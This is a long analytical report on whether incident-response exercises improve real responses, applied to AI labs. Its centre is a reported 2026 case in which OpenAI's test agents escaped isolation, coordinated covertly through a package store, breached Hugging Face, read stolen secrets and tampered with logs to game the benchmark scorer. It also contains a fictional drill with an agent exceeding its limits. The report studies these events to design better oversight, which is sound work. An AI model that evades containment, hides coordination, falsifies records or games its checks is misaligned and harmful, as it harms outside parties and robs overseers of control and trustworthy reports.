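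The bill probably got finished because it was a well-defined job. The health department and the Cabinet Office were responsible for it, they could complete it without paying for any hospital beds, and anyone could check whether a draft existed. Expanding social care had none of these advantages. The bill shows that a finding can still be acted on after several years and a change of prime minister, though it doesn't show that Cygnus saved lives.

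### Theater or poor follow-up

These cases offer a skeptic plenty of support. Hancock's reassurance is close to what Clarke would predict, and the inquiry concludes that exercise reports "became an end in themselves". British exercises between 2003 and 2016 repeatedly found the same gaps in testing, isolation and hospital capacity, which makes it hard to believe that the exercises were meant to close them.

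Defenders of exercises can reply that people running one just for show would have reported better results. Cygnus's findings were damning, and Pam's planners foresaw most of what went wrong in New Orleans. The exercises found the faults, but the organizations then neglected to fix them.

I find this reply mostly convincing about the exercises and less so as a defense of holding more of them.

If organizations usually neglect to fix the faults that exercises find, it makes little difference to the public whether the exercise or the follow-up was to blame. The follow-up, like the exercise, can also be just for show. The board that reassured Hancock looked like action but didn't meet for a year.

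Neither disaster shows what usually happens, because a city that arranged its buses after an exercise and then evacuated smoothly would not get a chapter in a Senate report. To settle the dispute, researchers would need every finding from a large set of exercises, published or not, with a record of how dangerous the fault was, who was responsible for fixing it, the promised date and the result of a retest. They would also need to know whether the same fault later appeared in a real incident. *Mitigating Latent Threats Identified through an Embedded In Situ Simulation Program* (Knight, MacGloin and colleagues, 2018) compared simulated and real problems in this way over seven years, but in a single intensive care unit.

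The most revealing comparison would be between the share of faults an organization fixes after exercises and the share it fixes after real incidents. If a lab fixes 30 percent of the faults found in exercises but 80 percent of those found in incidents, its managers don't take exercises seriously, and the skeptics are partly right. If it fixes 30 percent of both, the lab is bad at fixing faults in general, and canceling the exercises wouldn't help.

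Researchers could also randomly assign exercises to either ordinary reports or strict follow-up. If findings were independent, they would need about 120 in each group to reliably detect a rise from 28 to 45 percent. But in New Zealand, threats from the same course tended to be fixed or left unfixed together, so a trial that assigned whole courses would need roughly 50 courses in each group. If strict follow-up hardly changed how many dangerous faults got fixed, the skeptics would be largely right.

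### Rules for a lab's list

No one has tested the following rules as a package, but each addresses a point where the hospitals or governments lost findings.

1. Choose about five findings to act on and keep the rest in a log. Queensland's courses produced about six issues each and New Zealand's about 13, which may be part of the reason Queensland fixed a larger share. Choose by danger, because people will fix the easy ones anyway.

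2. Give each finding to one named person who controls the thing that needs to change, and give that person the staff time or money to change it. For the missing permission, this means the head of infrastructure, even if they weren't at the drill. Until the repair is done, one of the two people who have the permission should be on call.

3. Set a date, and decide in advance what happens if it passes. The UK inquiry wants governments to publish a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six, and the UK Government (2025) has published an update on that recommendation. An AI lab should move much faster, since its tools may be different in six months. A week for the report and a month for the first repairs would be reasonable.

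4. Test the same fault again before closing it, with someone who wasn't there the first time. A policy, a seminar or a briefing paper doesn't count as a repair. *In-situ Interprofessional Perinatal Drills* describes a maternity team that found 34 threats and, with structured debriefings and repeated training, reduced them and followed its emergency checklists more closely.

5. Report the open findings every month to an executive who can order both teams to do the work. If that executive decides a repair isn't worth the cost, they should say so in writing and sign it. The meeting has to survive a product launch, which is when a lab will most want to cancel it.

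## Whether the medical findings hold for AI incidents

The advice so far comes almost entirely from hospitals, with some from an oil spill, a hurricane and a flu exercise. AI organizations have held exercises too, but apparently nobody has shown that any of these improved the response to a later incident. The best available check on the medical findings is therefore a real incident, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Different people at OpenAI saw signs of trouble over about eight weeks, but nobody put them together in time. The best results from medical simulation apply to the part of this response that mattered least, because medical simulation mostly rehearses what happens after everyone knows there is an emergency.

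### What AI organizations have rehearsed

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held two AI tabletops in 2024, including the one with more than 50 experts described earlier. The exercises informed a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and government agencies can share information about AI security incidents. The US Army held tabletops with industry in 2026. RAND, a US research organization, runs a series called Day After AGI, about the decisions governments might face once AI matches human abilities in every area. In October 2026, Axios reported that AI labs had been rehearsing for political fallout.

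Judging by their subjects, these exercises are mostly about dealings between organizations, or between labs and politicians, which is a different problem from the one an engineer faces when a strange alert comes in on a Saturday. CISA's playbook comes closest to a changed response, because people can at least use it in the next incident. But OpenAI's account of its response in July 2026 mentions outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, the affected companies and two research groups, but not CISA or the playbook. OpenAI may have left them out of the account.

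Labs have also promised exercises in their safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage their models' risks. In its first framework, a December 2023 draft, OpenAI called for safety drills at least once a year. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic said it would run exercises for incidents such as the theft of its models. Neither promise included a standard staff had to meet.

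After the July incident, OpenAI published a long action plan. It includes automated attacks on the company's own defenses and regular checks that its technical controls work, but no exercise for the people who answer the alerts.

### How OpenAI's staff responded

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym, and had turned off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. They found that they could leave notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, and that they could reach the internet through it. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives these dates for what its staff saw and did:

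| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | On-call staff traced an alert to the hacking test and the message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the package store, and took it offline |
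| July 7 | Hacking tests resumed |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in, to ask as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| July 19, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the package store |
| July 19, 17:37 UTC | Responders began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

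OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on July 21. The agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13, so OpenAI learned of this roughly a week late.

The leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board, although on-call staff had found it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. When responders rebuilt the package store, they also happened to erase the board. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. By July 8, the agents were back on the internet and had built another board.

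OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how bad this was. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), fits the timeline better. It says the signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, and that weak escalation of early warnings contributed to the incident.

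Both accounts come from OpenAI, which has reason to be careful about what it admits. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reports that Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from advanced AI, for an independent investigation, but it asked them to cover only July 7 to July 13, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The missed warnings in May and June, the July 5 response and the July 19 shutdown fall outside those dates. No independent party has published a reconstruction of what the staff knew and why they made the decisions they did.

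There may also have been earlier warnings. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (Straits Times, 2026), republished from the New York Times, reports that two employees wrote to top executives months before the incident, warning that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times had seen the messages, so the exchange is fairly well established. The claim that no new security measures followed rests on the employees' account, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

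The Financial Times reported something similar about the company's training methods. People familiar with the matter said earlier tests had shown that models could escape and attempt real damage, according to an extract in OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race*.

### The four planned changes

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan when all this happened. It is adding a protocol for misbehaving models, with four parts:

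1. Severity triggers. The company will list the behaviors that staff must escalate, such as agents trying to get around a boundary or coordinating without permission, and the response that each level of severity requires.
2. An escalation protocol. This covers what happens when a monitor or an employee notices such behavior.
3. Response ownership. The plan will name more precisely which security, safety and other teams must take part.
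4. Decision rights. OpenAI will clarify who decides to pause or end the activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

For the most severe alerts, the company also expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is a false positive. A designer can try out these changes on the four occasions when OpenAI might have acted sooner.

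In late May, the warning came from people who noticed something odd, so there may have been no page to start the clock. The second change could have helped if the team had realized that the protocol covered observations like theirs.

On June 27, responders had an explanation for the alert: a test that asks agents to hack will produce activity that looks like hacking. A tired engineer could easily call that a false positive. The first change would matter more here than the time limit, because OpenAI now lists unauthorized coordination between agents as an example of behavior that may require escalation.

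By July 7, responders had taken the package store offline and rebuilt it. The mistake was restarting the tests. OpenAI now wants to decide who can approve a restart, but an approver who knew only what the leaders knew that day might well have agreed to it.

The time limit would have made the clearest difference on July 19. A pause at 12:33 would have come five hours earlier than the real one, and before agents began using stolen credentials at 14:43 to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. But OpenAI connected the alert to the hacking tests only later, so the responders may not have known at 12:33 what to pause. The pause would also have come too late to affect the break-in at Hugging Face, which had ended six days before.

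OpenAI now runs monitors that read the agents' reasoning as they write it. It estimates that these would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which is a stronger argument for its new system. If the estimate is right, the 30-minute rule could have prevented the break-in. But OpenAI tuned the monitors during its investigation to catch behavior it already knew about, so the estimate may be too optimistic about the next incident, which could look different.

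### How a lab's emergency differs from a hospital's

Most of the strong medical evidence concerns emergencies such as a cardiac arrest or a baby's shoulder getting stuck during birth. OpenAI's incident differed from these in several ways that affect what an exercise can teach.

| | Cardiac arrest or stuck shoulder | OpenAI's incident |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | A crisis that staff can see | A network scan, an outage and some odd account activity, weeks apart |
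| Right action | Known and taught | Unclear, and expensive if wrong |
| People needed | Mostly in or near one room | Security, safety, alignment and research teams |
| Cause | Doesn't respond to what the staff plan | Agents that looked for a new route when one closed |
| Records | Notes, monitors and sometimes video | Logs that the agents had tried to alter |
| Who gets hurt | The patient in front of the team | Another company |

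The contrast is less sharp than it looks in the table. Hospital patients also decline slowly, and nurses and doctors miss it. Many wards therefore use scoring systems under which staff call for help when a patient's pulse, breathing or blood pressure crosses a set limit. OpenAI's severity triggers apply the same idea. Rudolph's anesthesiologists clung to a wrong diagnosis as the evidence against it grew, much as people explained away the June alert. If anything, the research on maternity drills and chest compressions is the wrong medical research for a lab to copy first.

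A bigger difference is that AI agents can alter the records of an incident, whereas a nurse's notes may be wrong or incomplete but can't be altered by the illness. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents' work included "a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions", to make the test's automatic scorer count the problems as properly solved. The agents also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform, so the company's staff could not safely assume that no intruder was reading their discussion of the intrusion.

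Reconstructing events was slow even with good access. The outside investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that they spent six days working out how the agents had organized themselves. During an incident, responders must make their first decision within minutes, using a small part of the same material.

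### Shutdown drills help with the last few hours

The best-supported medical finding, that practice improves how people do a well-defined task in a real emergency, should hold for stopping an agent.

OpenAI's staff would probably have benefited from the practice. They took 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert to stop the first tests, though they may have spent much of that time finding the cause. The company is now building a tool that lets responders halt tests by type, agent or task, which suggests that they had no quick way to do so. Once they had begun, they moved fast. In the first hours of July 20, they disabled 311 parts of the package store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

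Stopping every copy of the model took longer. OpenAI had reports by July 23 that everything using that family of models was shut down, then found one more version running and stopped it on July 29. A functional drill could expose this problem with little effort. Someone places test copies of a model in parts of the company's systems that are easy to overlook, and the facilitator then names the model and asks the team to find and stop every copy. The team may miss more copies than it expects.

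Still, if drills had cut the delay on July 19 to half an hour, they would have saved about five hours in an incident that had been building for eight weeks. The agents did a good deal of damage inside OpenAI's own systems during those hours, so a faster response would have helped OpenAI, but it would not have reduced the harm to Hugging Face. A lab that drills only its shutdown will improve the part of its response where the evidence for drilling is strongest, but it may still first learn of an incident from an outsider's blog post.

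### Recognition needs a different kind of exercise

Participants in a medical simulation usually know that something is about to go wrong because they have walked into a simulation room. Most AI tabletops have the same flaw, since everyone has set aside two hours for an incident. Exercises like these can't test whether participants would recognize an incident they weren't expecting.

The finding that the task matters more than the setting therefore still holds, but the task is different. An engineer has to tell a dangerous alert from dozens of harmless ones during a test that is meant to look alarming. To practice this, engineers need some scenarios in which nothing is wrong. Otherwise they will learn to pause everything, a habit that looks excellent in the exercise but that a lab with a release date will soon abandon.

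A lab could prepare short files of alerts and logs, some from harmless tests and some from incidents, and give on-call staff ten minutes to decide whether to ignore, escalate or pause. OpenAI's evidence from June 27 would make a good file, but the lab would have to change the names and details because people in the field already know how that incident ended.

Researchers could use the same files to test whether severity triggers work by randomly giving half the engineers a written list of triggers and leaving the rest to their own judgment. Each engineer can review the files alone. If 30 percent of engineers escalated a file like the June one without the list and 60 percent did so with it, about 42 people per group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. The researchers should also count how often each group escalated the harmless files. If the list doubled both rates, it would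 have made engineers escalate more often without making them any better at telling real incidents from harmless ones.

Realism is easier to judge than it was a year ago, when hardly anyone had dealt with a runaway agent. Sabin notes that in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Incidents at three labs are a small sample, but planners can compare them and look for the decisions they have in common. Because this kind of event is no longer entirely new, some of what responders had to invent in July can go into a checklist.

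### The right people in the debriefing

Debriefing probably carries over better than any other medical finding, and it may be most useful after real near misses. OpenAI had one on July 5. Its responders identified how the agents had gained control, blocked that route, removed the shared credential and reported the flaw to the software's maker the next day. This was good work by the standards of most security teams, but they traced a fault in the software and restarted the tests without the leaders learning that the agents had been communicating with one another.

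A debriefing among the people who handled the outage might not have changed that, because people can list only what they noticed. The debriefing also needed the staff who had dealt with the June alert and, ideally, the team that had seen the message board in May. In a hospital, the people who know what happened to the patient are mostly those who were in the room, but a lab has to find the people who know about an incident. One easy way would be to search for every alert from the same test or model over the previous two months and invite whoever handled it.

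The debriefer could then use Rudolph's method on the decision in June:

"You traced the scan to the hacking test and advised letting the test run. That worried me, because these agents weren't supposed to be able to talk to each other. How did it look to you?"

OpenAI hasn't published the responders' reasons, so we can only guess at them. If the responders thought the agents' behavior was normal for a hacking test, a list of triggers would help. If they didn't know that the agents were supposed to be separate, a better briefing for on-call staff would help. If they felt that stopping the company's tests was a decision for someone more senior, clear decision rights would help.

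People will answer such questions honestly only if they feel safe, and recent firings at OpenAI can't have helped. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company fired three members of its safety staff around the start of October, two of whom had helped investigate the incident. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, and it has not linked the firings to the incident or to their contact with METR. One of the three says the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. In a joint letter, the three write that colleagues are now "afraid to speak" up.

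The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. But what people say in a debriefing depends on what they believe will happen to them, and an engineer who believes the letter will say less. The medical advice to agree on rules for confidentiality and discipline before an exercise therefore still applies. It probably matters more at a lab, because an engineer who admits to dismissing an alert may be describing something that several attorneys general are investigating, while a nurse who admits to a mistake in a simulation hasn't harmed a patient.

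As suggested earlier, a team debriefing itself can use chat messages and system logs as a record of what happened. Messages between colleagues should still be fairly reliable, but logs that an agent could have edited are not. The lab needs a copy of the logs that its agents can't reach, and an exercise should sometimes include a false log entry to test whether anyone checks it against that copy.

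### Practice before a restart

The medical finding that skills fade within months presumably applies to engineers too. The specific intervals from medicine are less useful, because a lab's systems can change faster than its staff forget. An engineer who had practiced isolating OpenAI's package store in June would have faced a different version on July 6. Later that month, the company removed the software from that research environment.

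The models change too, whereas cardiac arrest happens in much the same way from one patient to the next. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the incident to be unusually persistent and to work well with other agents. Staff with long experience of earlier models may have known how those models behaved when they got stuck, but this one kept trying.

The case therefore strengthens the argument for tying practice to changes. It also suggests practicing at two times that a fixed schedule would miss, before a lab starts testing a model that is clearly more capable than the last and before it restarts a test that it had to stop. Before a restart, responders could spend half an hour on one question: if the agents are still trying to do what they were doing last week, how would they do it now, and how would we know?

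Training together is also useful for AI incidents, but for a different purpose. The Bristol midwives and doctors practiced with colleagues they already worked beside. OpenAI says that recognizing strange behavior in agents can take expertise from its alignment, safety, security and post-training teams. Members of these teams may hardly know one another, so the main benefit of a joint exercise may be learning who else would want to hear about an odd log entry. A tabletop can teach this well, and this is one of the few respects in which the case for tabletops is stronger for AI incidents than for medicine.

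### Repairs that don't stay repaired

Hospitals in the New Zealand study had fixed 28 percent of their faults after three months. OpenAI's security team found a serious fault on July 5 and had a fix running by the early hours of July 6. About two days later, the agents got back on the internet by a different route.

Retesting a fault before closing it is still necessary after an AI incident, but it isn't enough, because an agent with the same task and incentives may look for another way to reach its goal. A hospital that removes concentrated potassium from its wards doesn't have this problem. OpenAI's repair seems to have passed the obvious test, since three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed on July 6. The lab also has to test whether an agent can reach the same goal by some other path, preferably by having other agents try it in a properly isolated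 copy of the system. OpenAI's plan to have its own models attack its defenses regularly is a sensible step toward this.

Faults in the organization are more like the potassium. If no rule requires anyone to tell the head of incident response about a message board, the lab can write one, and no agent will get around it by exploiting a software flaw. Exercises are good at finding these faults, which are the ones OpenAI's four changes address. But in hospitals, teamwork problems were among the hardest to fix, so the lab should expect these changes to take longer than a software patch and should test them more than once.

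### What a drill could not have fixed

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. Practice can't help engineers respond to an alert that doesn't exist. A good facilitator could have found the gap by asking how the team would know that agents had left the test, then asking to see the alert. Closing the gap would still have taken engineers and computing power.

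The responders also could not have known about flaws that nobody had discovered. The Stack reports that an OpenAI engineer, Abhishek Bhardwaj, gave a public talk on July 1 about keeping agents contained. He warned that a model might try to take over a machine in an "overzealous" attempt to help, and recommended running each agent in its own stripped-down virtual machine. OpenAI did not require this for all work in that research environment until July 20. Requiring it earlier might not have been enough, because the agents got out through the package store, which the company had deliberately let them use. Jason Keirstead, a security executive at another company, told The Stack that giving them that access was unnecessary. Whether to give agents such access is a design question, and a drill would have been a very indirect way to answer it.

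The reported exchange with the two employees is the part of the case that most challenges the value of exercises. If the account is accurate, executives had the finding a good exercise would have produced, in writing and months ahead, and decided that the release date mattered more. A drill would have cost more to produce the same finding and, by Clarke's argument, might also have given them a reason to feel prepared.

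Researchers who study debriefing could reply that executives who had struggled through a decision to pause in an exercise might have read those emails differently. That is possible, but nobody has tested it. The incident clearly changed their minds. OpenAI stopped all training of the model, paused some training of models it meant to release, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned run, at what it calls significant cost. An exercise would have to be extraordinarily good to have even a fraction of that effect. It might come closer if the executives had to decide during the exercise how many days of delay they would accept in response to such a warning, and then sign the number.

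The speed of AI incidents also limits what people can do. After one agent worked out how to get files from a Hugging Face server, hundreds of agents were using the method within hours. OpenAI wants software to eventually shut down the most serious cases without waiting for a person. If that works, engineers will have less need to practice the shutdown and will be left to decide when to restart the tests.

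## Two exercises worked through, for a lab and for a deployer

OpenAI's incident suggests that a lab should first rehearse getting separate warnings to the same person. A deployer has to worry about losing the model it depends on just when it needs to find out what that model did. Both exercises below are fictional, including the companies, people and systems. Planners should replace the invented times and staff numbers with their own.

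### A lab with three clues

In this invented scenario, a lab is testing a research agent called Larch, which writes and runs code in a closed environment. Copies of Larch send their code to a build server, a machine that turns code into working programs. Before the exercise, the planners write down what is really happening. The build server will fetch a file from any address listed in a settings file. Some copies of Larch have discovered this and are using it to download answers to their test questions from a university library's public database. They are outside the limits the lab set and their requests are slowing the library's service, though they have stolen nothing.

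This is fairly mild compared with recent incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes agents that were instructed to use only local files but uploaded a workbook to public hosting services so that other agents could fetch it.

Three people each see part of the problem. A researcher sees a log entry with an outside address. The on-call infrastructure engineer gets an alert that the build server's disk is full. The head of customer support gets an annoyed email from a librarian. Each clue has a boring explanation. The address could be left over from an old setting, disks often fill up, and the librarian might be complaining about an ordinary web crawler.

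Nobody announces that an incident has begun. Every drill message should carry the word "exercise", but if only the three clues had that label, it would reveal which messages matter. So over two days the planners also send each of the three people two harmless practice messages with the same label, and ask them to treat everything as they would the real thing. The planners can also use the harmless messages to check whether anyone is escalating everything.

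People who know that practice messages are coming will still be more alert than usual, so the exercise will make the lab's response look somewhat better than it would be in a real incident. Spreading the messages over two weeks would help, if the observers have the time.

The exercise has two objectives:

1. Someone who has one clue finds another and pages the incident lead within 60 minutes of the librarian's email.
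2. Within 30 minutes of the page, the incident lead gets a written decision on whether to pause Larch from the person with the power to pause it, and an engineer copies the logs before anyone stops anything.

The 30 minutes come from OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts. Shutdown speed is not an objective, because the short drill every six weeks covers it. Brazil's warning about hospital simulations that try to train people and test systems at the same time probably applies here.

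| Role | Who takes it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher, on-call engineer, head of support | Whoever really has the job that day | Each receives one clue and two harmless messages |
| Incident lead | The person on the real schedule | Answers the page and runs the response |
| Person who may pause Larch | The real executive or their actual deputy | Decides, and writes down why |
| Training lead | The manager who would lose a week of work | Argues against a pause |
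| Counsel | A lawyer who would handle a real incident | Drafts the first notice |
| Facilitator | Someone who manages none of the players | Sends the injects, plays the librarian and leads the debriefing |
| Technical controller | An engineer from another team | Builds the logs and answers questions about them |
| Two observers | Anyone who can write quickly | One follows the incident lead and the other follows the chat channels |

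A 15-minute pre-briefing on the Monday covers the phrase that stops the exercise, what the observers will record, and who will see their notes. The engineer's on-call partner stays out of the exercise and watches for real alerts.

### The lab's injects

The lab holds the exercise on Tuesday, December 15, and Wednesday, December 16, 2026.

| Time | Inject | What the planners hope to see |
|---|---|---|
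| Tuesday, 10:10 | The researcher gets a log entry in which a Larch job lists an outside address | The researcher asks whether Larch should be able to reach it, and tells someone on another team |
| Tuesday, 16:30 | The engineer gets an alert that the build server's disk is full | The engineer copies the files before deleting them, and checks which jobs wrote them |
| Wednesday, 9:15 | The librarian emails support about thousands of requests a night from one of the lab's addresses | The head of support contacts security before sending an apology |
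| Wednesday, 9:45, if nobody has linked two clues | The librarian sends a list of request times, which match the build server's busiest hours | Someone asks what was running then |
| After the page, or at 10:15 | The main log shows no jobs overnight, but a protected copy shows 412 | The team compares the two and stops trusting the main log |
| 15 minutes later | The training lead says a pause would delay a January release by a week, and asks for proof | The executive decides anyway and gives a reason |
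| 25 minutes later | A search finds Larch running in a second environment that uses the same build server | The team applies the decision to both, or explains why not |
| 30 minutes later | The facilitator asks counsel when the lab first knew that its model was involved | Counsel writes down a time and starts the first notice |

If nobody has paged the incident lead by 10:15, the facilitator tells the team that the three messages are related, and the observers record a miss. The team then continues so that the morning four people set aside isn't wasted. If the researcher and the engineer compare notes on Tuesday and the executive is free, the facilitator brings the rest of the exercise forward.

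The observers assess whether someone entitled to make the decision makes it in time and gives a reason that others can examine later. They don't mark a pause as the right answer. A pause looks obvious to the planners because they know what Larch is doing, but at 10:30 the executive has only an untrustworthy log and a complaint from a library.

### What the lab does for real

The players use the lab's real tools to page people, search the invented logs and, if they decide on a pause, stop a test agent. They get no card naming the executive who can pause Larch, so they have to find that person from the lab's real documents and reach them on a real phone.

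Everything else can be simple, since fitting the task usually matters more than looks. The librarian can be a few lines of plain text, as long as the request times match the logs.

For the decision to pause, a lab could start from the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry guide for security teams. In its sample chart, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does the work, and lawyers are consulted. This division is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the engineer should wait if the lawyer can't be reached. The lab should decide this before the exercise, then use the exercise to check whether the engineer knows what was decided.

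The framework also recommends making forensic copies before containing an incident, so the second objective puts the logs first. In this scenario, the library has a few more slow minutes while the engineer copies them. If Larch were flooding a hospital's database, waiting could be indefensible. The incident lead can set a limit of, say, ten minutes, after which the engineer stops the agent even if the copying isn't finished.

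The observers write down times and exact words, and keep their opinions for later. Their sheet has six entries:

- when each person opened their clue, and what they took it to be
- when they first mentioned it to someone on another team
- how long the incident lead took to answer the page
- how many people the team asked before it found the one who could pause Larch
- whether the copying came before the stopping, and what the executive gave as a reason
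- how many of the harmless messages anyone escalated

### Debriefing the lab

The debriefing begins at 11:10 and lasts an hour. The facilitator has a script because, in Cheng's trial, a script helped beginners mainly by preventing bad debriefings. The script allows more time than usual to establish what happened, since no one in the room saw all of it.

1. Reactions, 5 minutes. "How was that?" The people who got the first messages answer before the executive does.
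2. Timeline, 15 minutes, on a board. "When did you first think something might be wrong, and who did you tell?" Everyone adds their own entries, and the observers fill in the gaps.
3. The log entry, 12 minutes. "You read it on Tuesday morning and put it down to an old setting. That worried me, because Larch shouldn't be able to reach anything outside. What did it look like to you?" Then, to the others, "Who else would have left it?"
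4. The pause, 13 minutes. "You asked for more evidence before deciding. I was torn, because a week is expensive but the requests were still going out. What would have been enough?"
5. Repairs, 10 minutes. "Would someone new on shift tonight run into the same problem?" If so, the group chooses a fix and names an owner before anyone leaves.
6. Close, 5 minutes. "What will you do the next time a message like yours arrives?"

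The facilitator will have to adapt the third and fourth steps if the team does well. If the team links the clues in ten minutes, the facilitator should be as curious about why as if it had failed. The reason may be that the engineer and the researcher have lunch together on Wednesdays, which the lab can't rely on.

### Three repairs and a retest

Suppose the exercise reveals three faults worth fixing. The facilitator sends the report by December 23, and the lab retests all three repairs on January 20, 2027.

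| Fault | Repair | Owner and date | Retest on January 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support could reach security only through an inbox that someone checks once a day | Support staff can page security directly | Head of security, January 8 | Another support worker gets a new complaint, with no hint that it matters |
| The on-call engineer couldn't open the protected logs | Everyone on call can read them | Head of infrastructure, December 23 | Another engineer opens them at night from their own account |
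| The team asked four people before it found the one who could pause Larch | The paging tool lists that person and a deputy, and updates with the schedule | Head of research, January 15 | A newcomer has five minutes to reach one of them |

All three repairs change a tool or a permission. The New Zealand hospitals fixed equipment faults far more often than teamwork faults, so it helps to turn "support and security should talk more" into a button that someone can build. The button won't help a support worker see why a librarian's complaint matters, so the retest uses an unfamiliar complaint. If a repair fails, the fault stays open and goes to the executive who reviews the list each month.

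### Reporting deadlines and the exercise clock

The last inject raises a legal question because several reporting deadlines start when a lab learns certain facts. Suppose the lab realizes at 10:20 on Wednesday that Larch is responsible. The table shows when a first report would be due under each rule if the event qualified.

| Rule | Whom it covers in December 2026 | First report or disclosure due | Date for Larch |
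|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | No fixed date |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers that choose to follow it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | December 21, as a cybersecurity breach |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | December 31 |
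| New York RAISE Act | Nobody until January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | December 19, had it applied |
| OpenAI's own targets | OpenAI, voluntarily | 6 business days if ready for disclosure, 12 after a minor investigation, longer for complex cases | December 24, for a lab with the same 6-day target |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement starts on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code is voluntary, but incident reporting is a legal duty. Under the Code's text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers follow their first report with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

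The draft guidance on deployers concerns a separate EU duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. That duty is not yet in force because a July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* says the duty will apply from December 2, 2027, for sensitive uses such as employment and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

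New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says the 72 hours run from the developer's determination, whereas California's 15 days run from discovery. The retest on January 20 should therefore use a new card. Counsel will also need a different form, because a New York report must include the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description of it (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

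Larch probably falls below California's threshold. Under the Code, counsel would have to argue about whether slowing a library's database is a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI's voluntary process is broader. Any employee can flag a suspected case and, if overruled, take it to senior leadership. A lab with such a rule could add an inject in which the researcher's manager dismisses the log entry. One of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September dated from the previous October, so meeting its new targets would be a considerable change.

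Players can't spend five days on an exercise, but planners can work backwards from the shortest reporting deadline, which for a lab is California's 24 hours when lives are at risk. If counsel needs four hours to draft a report and an executive needs two to approve it, a warning has to reach counsel within 18 hours. In the exercise, 24 hours and 5 minutes pass between the log entry and the latest time for the page. A regulator probably wouldn't count a puzzling log entry as discovery, but a lab whose teams take a day to pass on a warning is very unlikely to meet a 24-hour deadline.

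Counsel has 15 minutes for a first draft, which is less absurd than it sounds. The Code's initial report has seven parts:

1. the dates of the incident
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events
4. the model involved
5. the material that shows the model's part in it
6. the lab's response
7. anything the lab recommends that the authorities do

The causes can wait for a later report, and the lab can record that some information is still missing. Counsel should also write "initial report" at the top, because act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* suggests that the European Commission's template has no clear field for that. The article also notes the Commission's position that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but leaves open whether this will hold in practice.

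None of these deadlines covers how fast to stop an agent. A team could meet all of them while Larch ran for another two days, so the time limits for paging someone and pausing the agent have to be much shorter than the legal deadlines.

### When a deployer loses its model

The deployer's exercise combines a misbehaving agent with the loss of the model that runs it. Such a loss has already happened. On Friday, June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so it had to shut the models down for everyone.

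Anthropic announced the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same day, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* recounts, so its customers could have had at most a few hours' warning. The models came back on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), so a deployer that relied on one of them was without it for 19 days.

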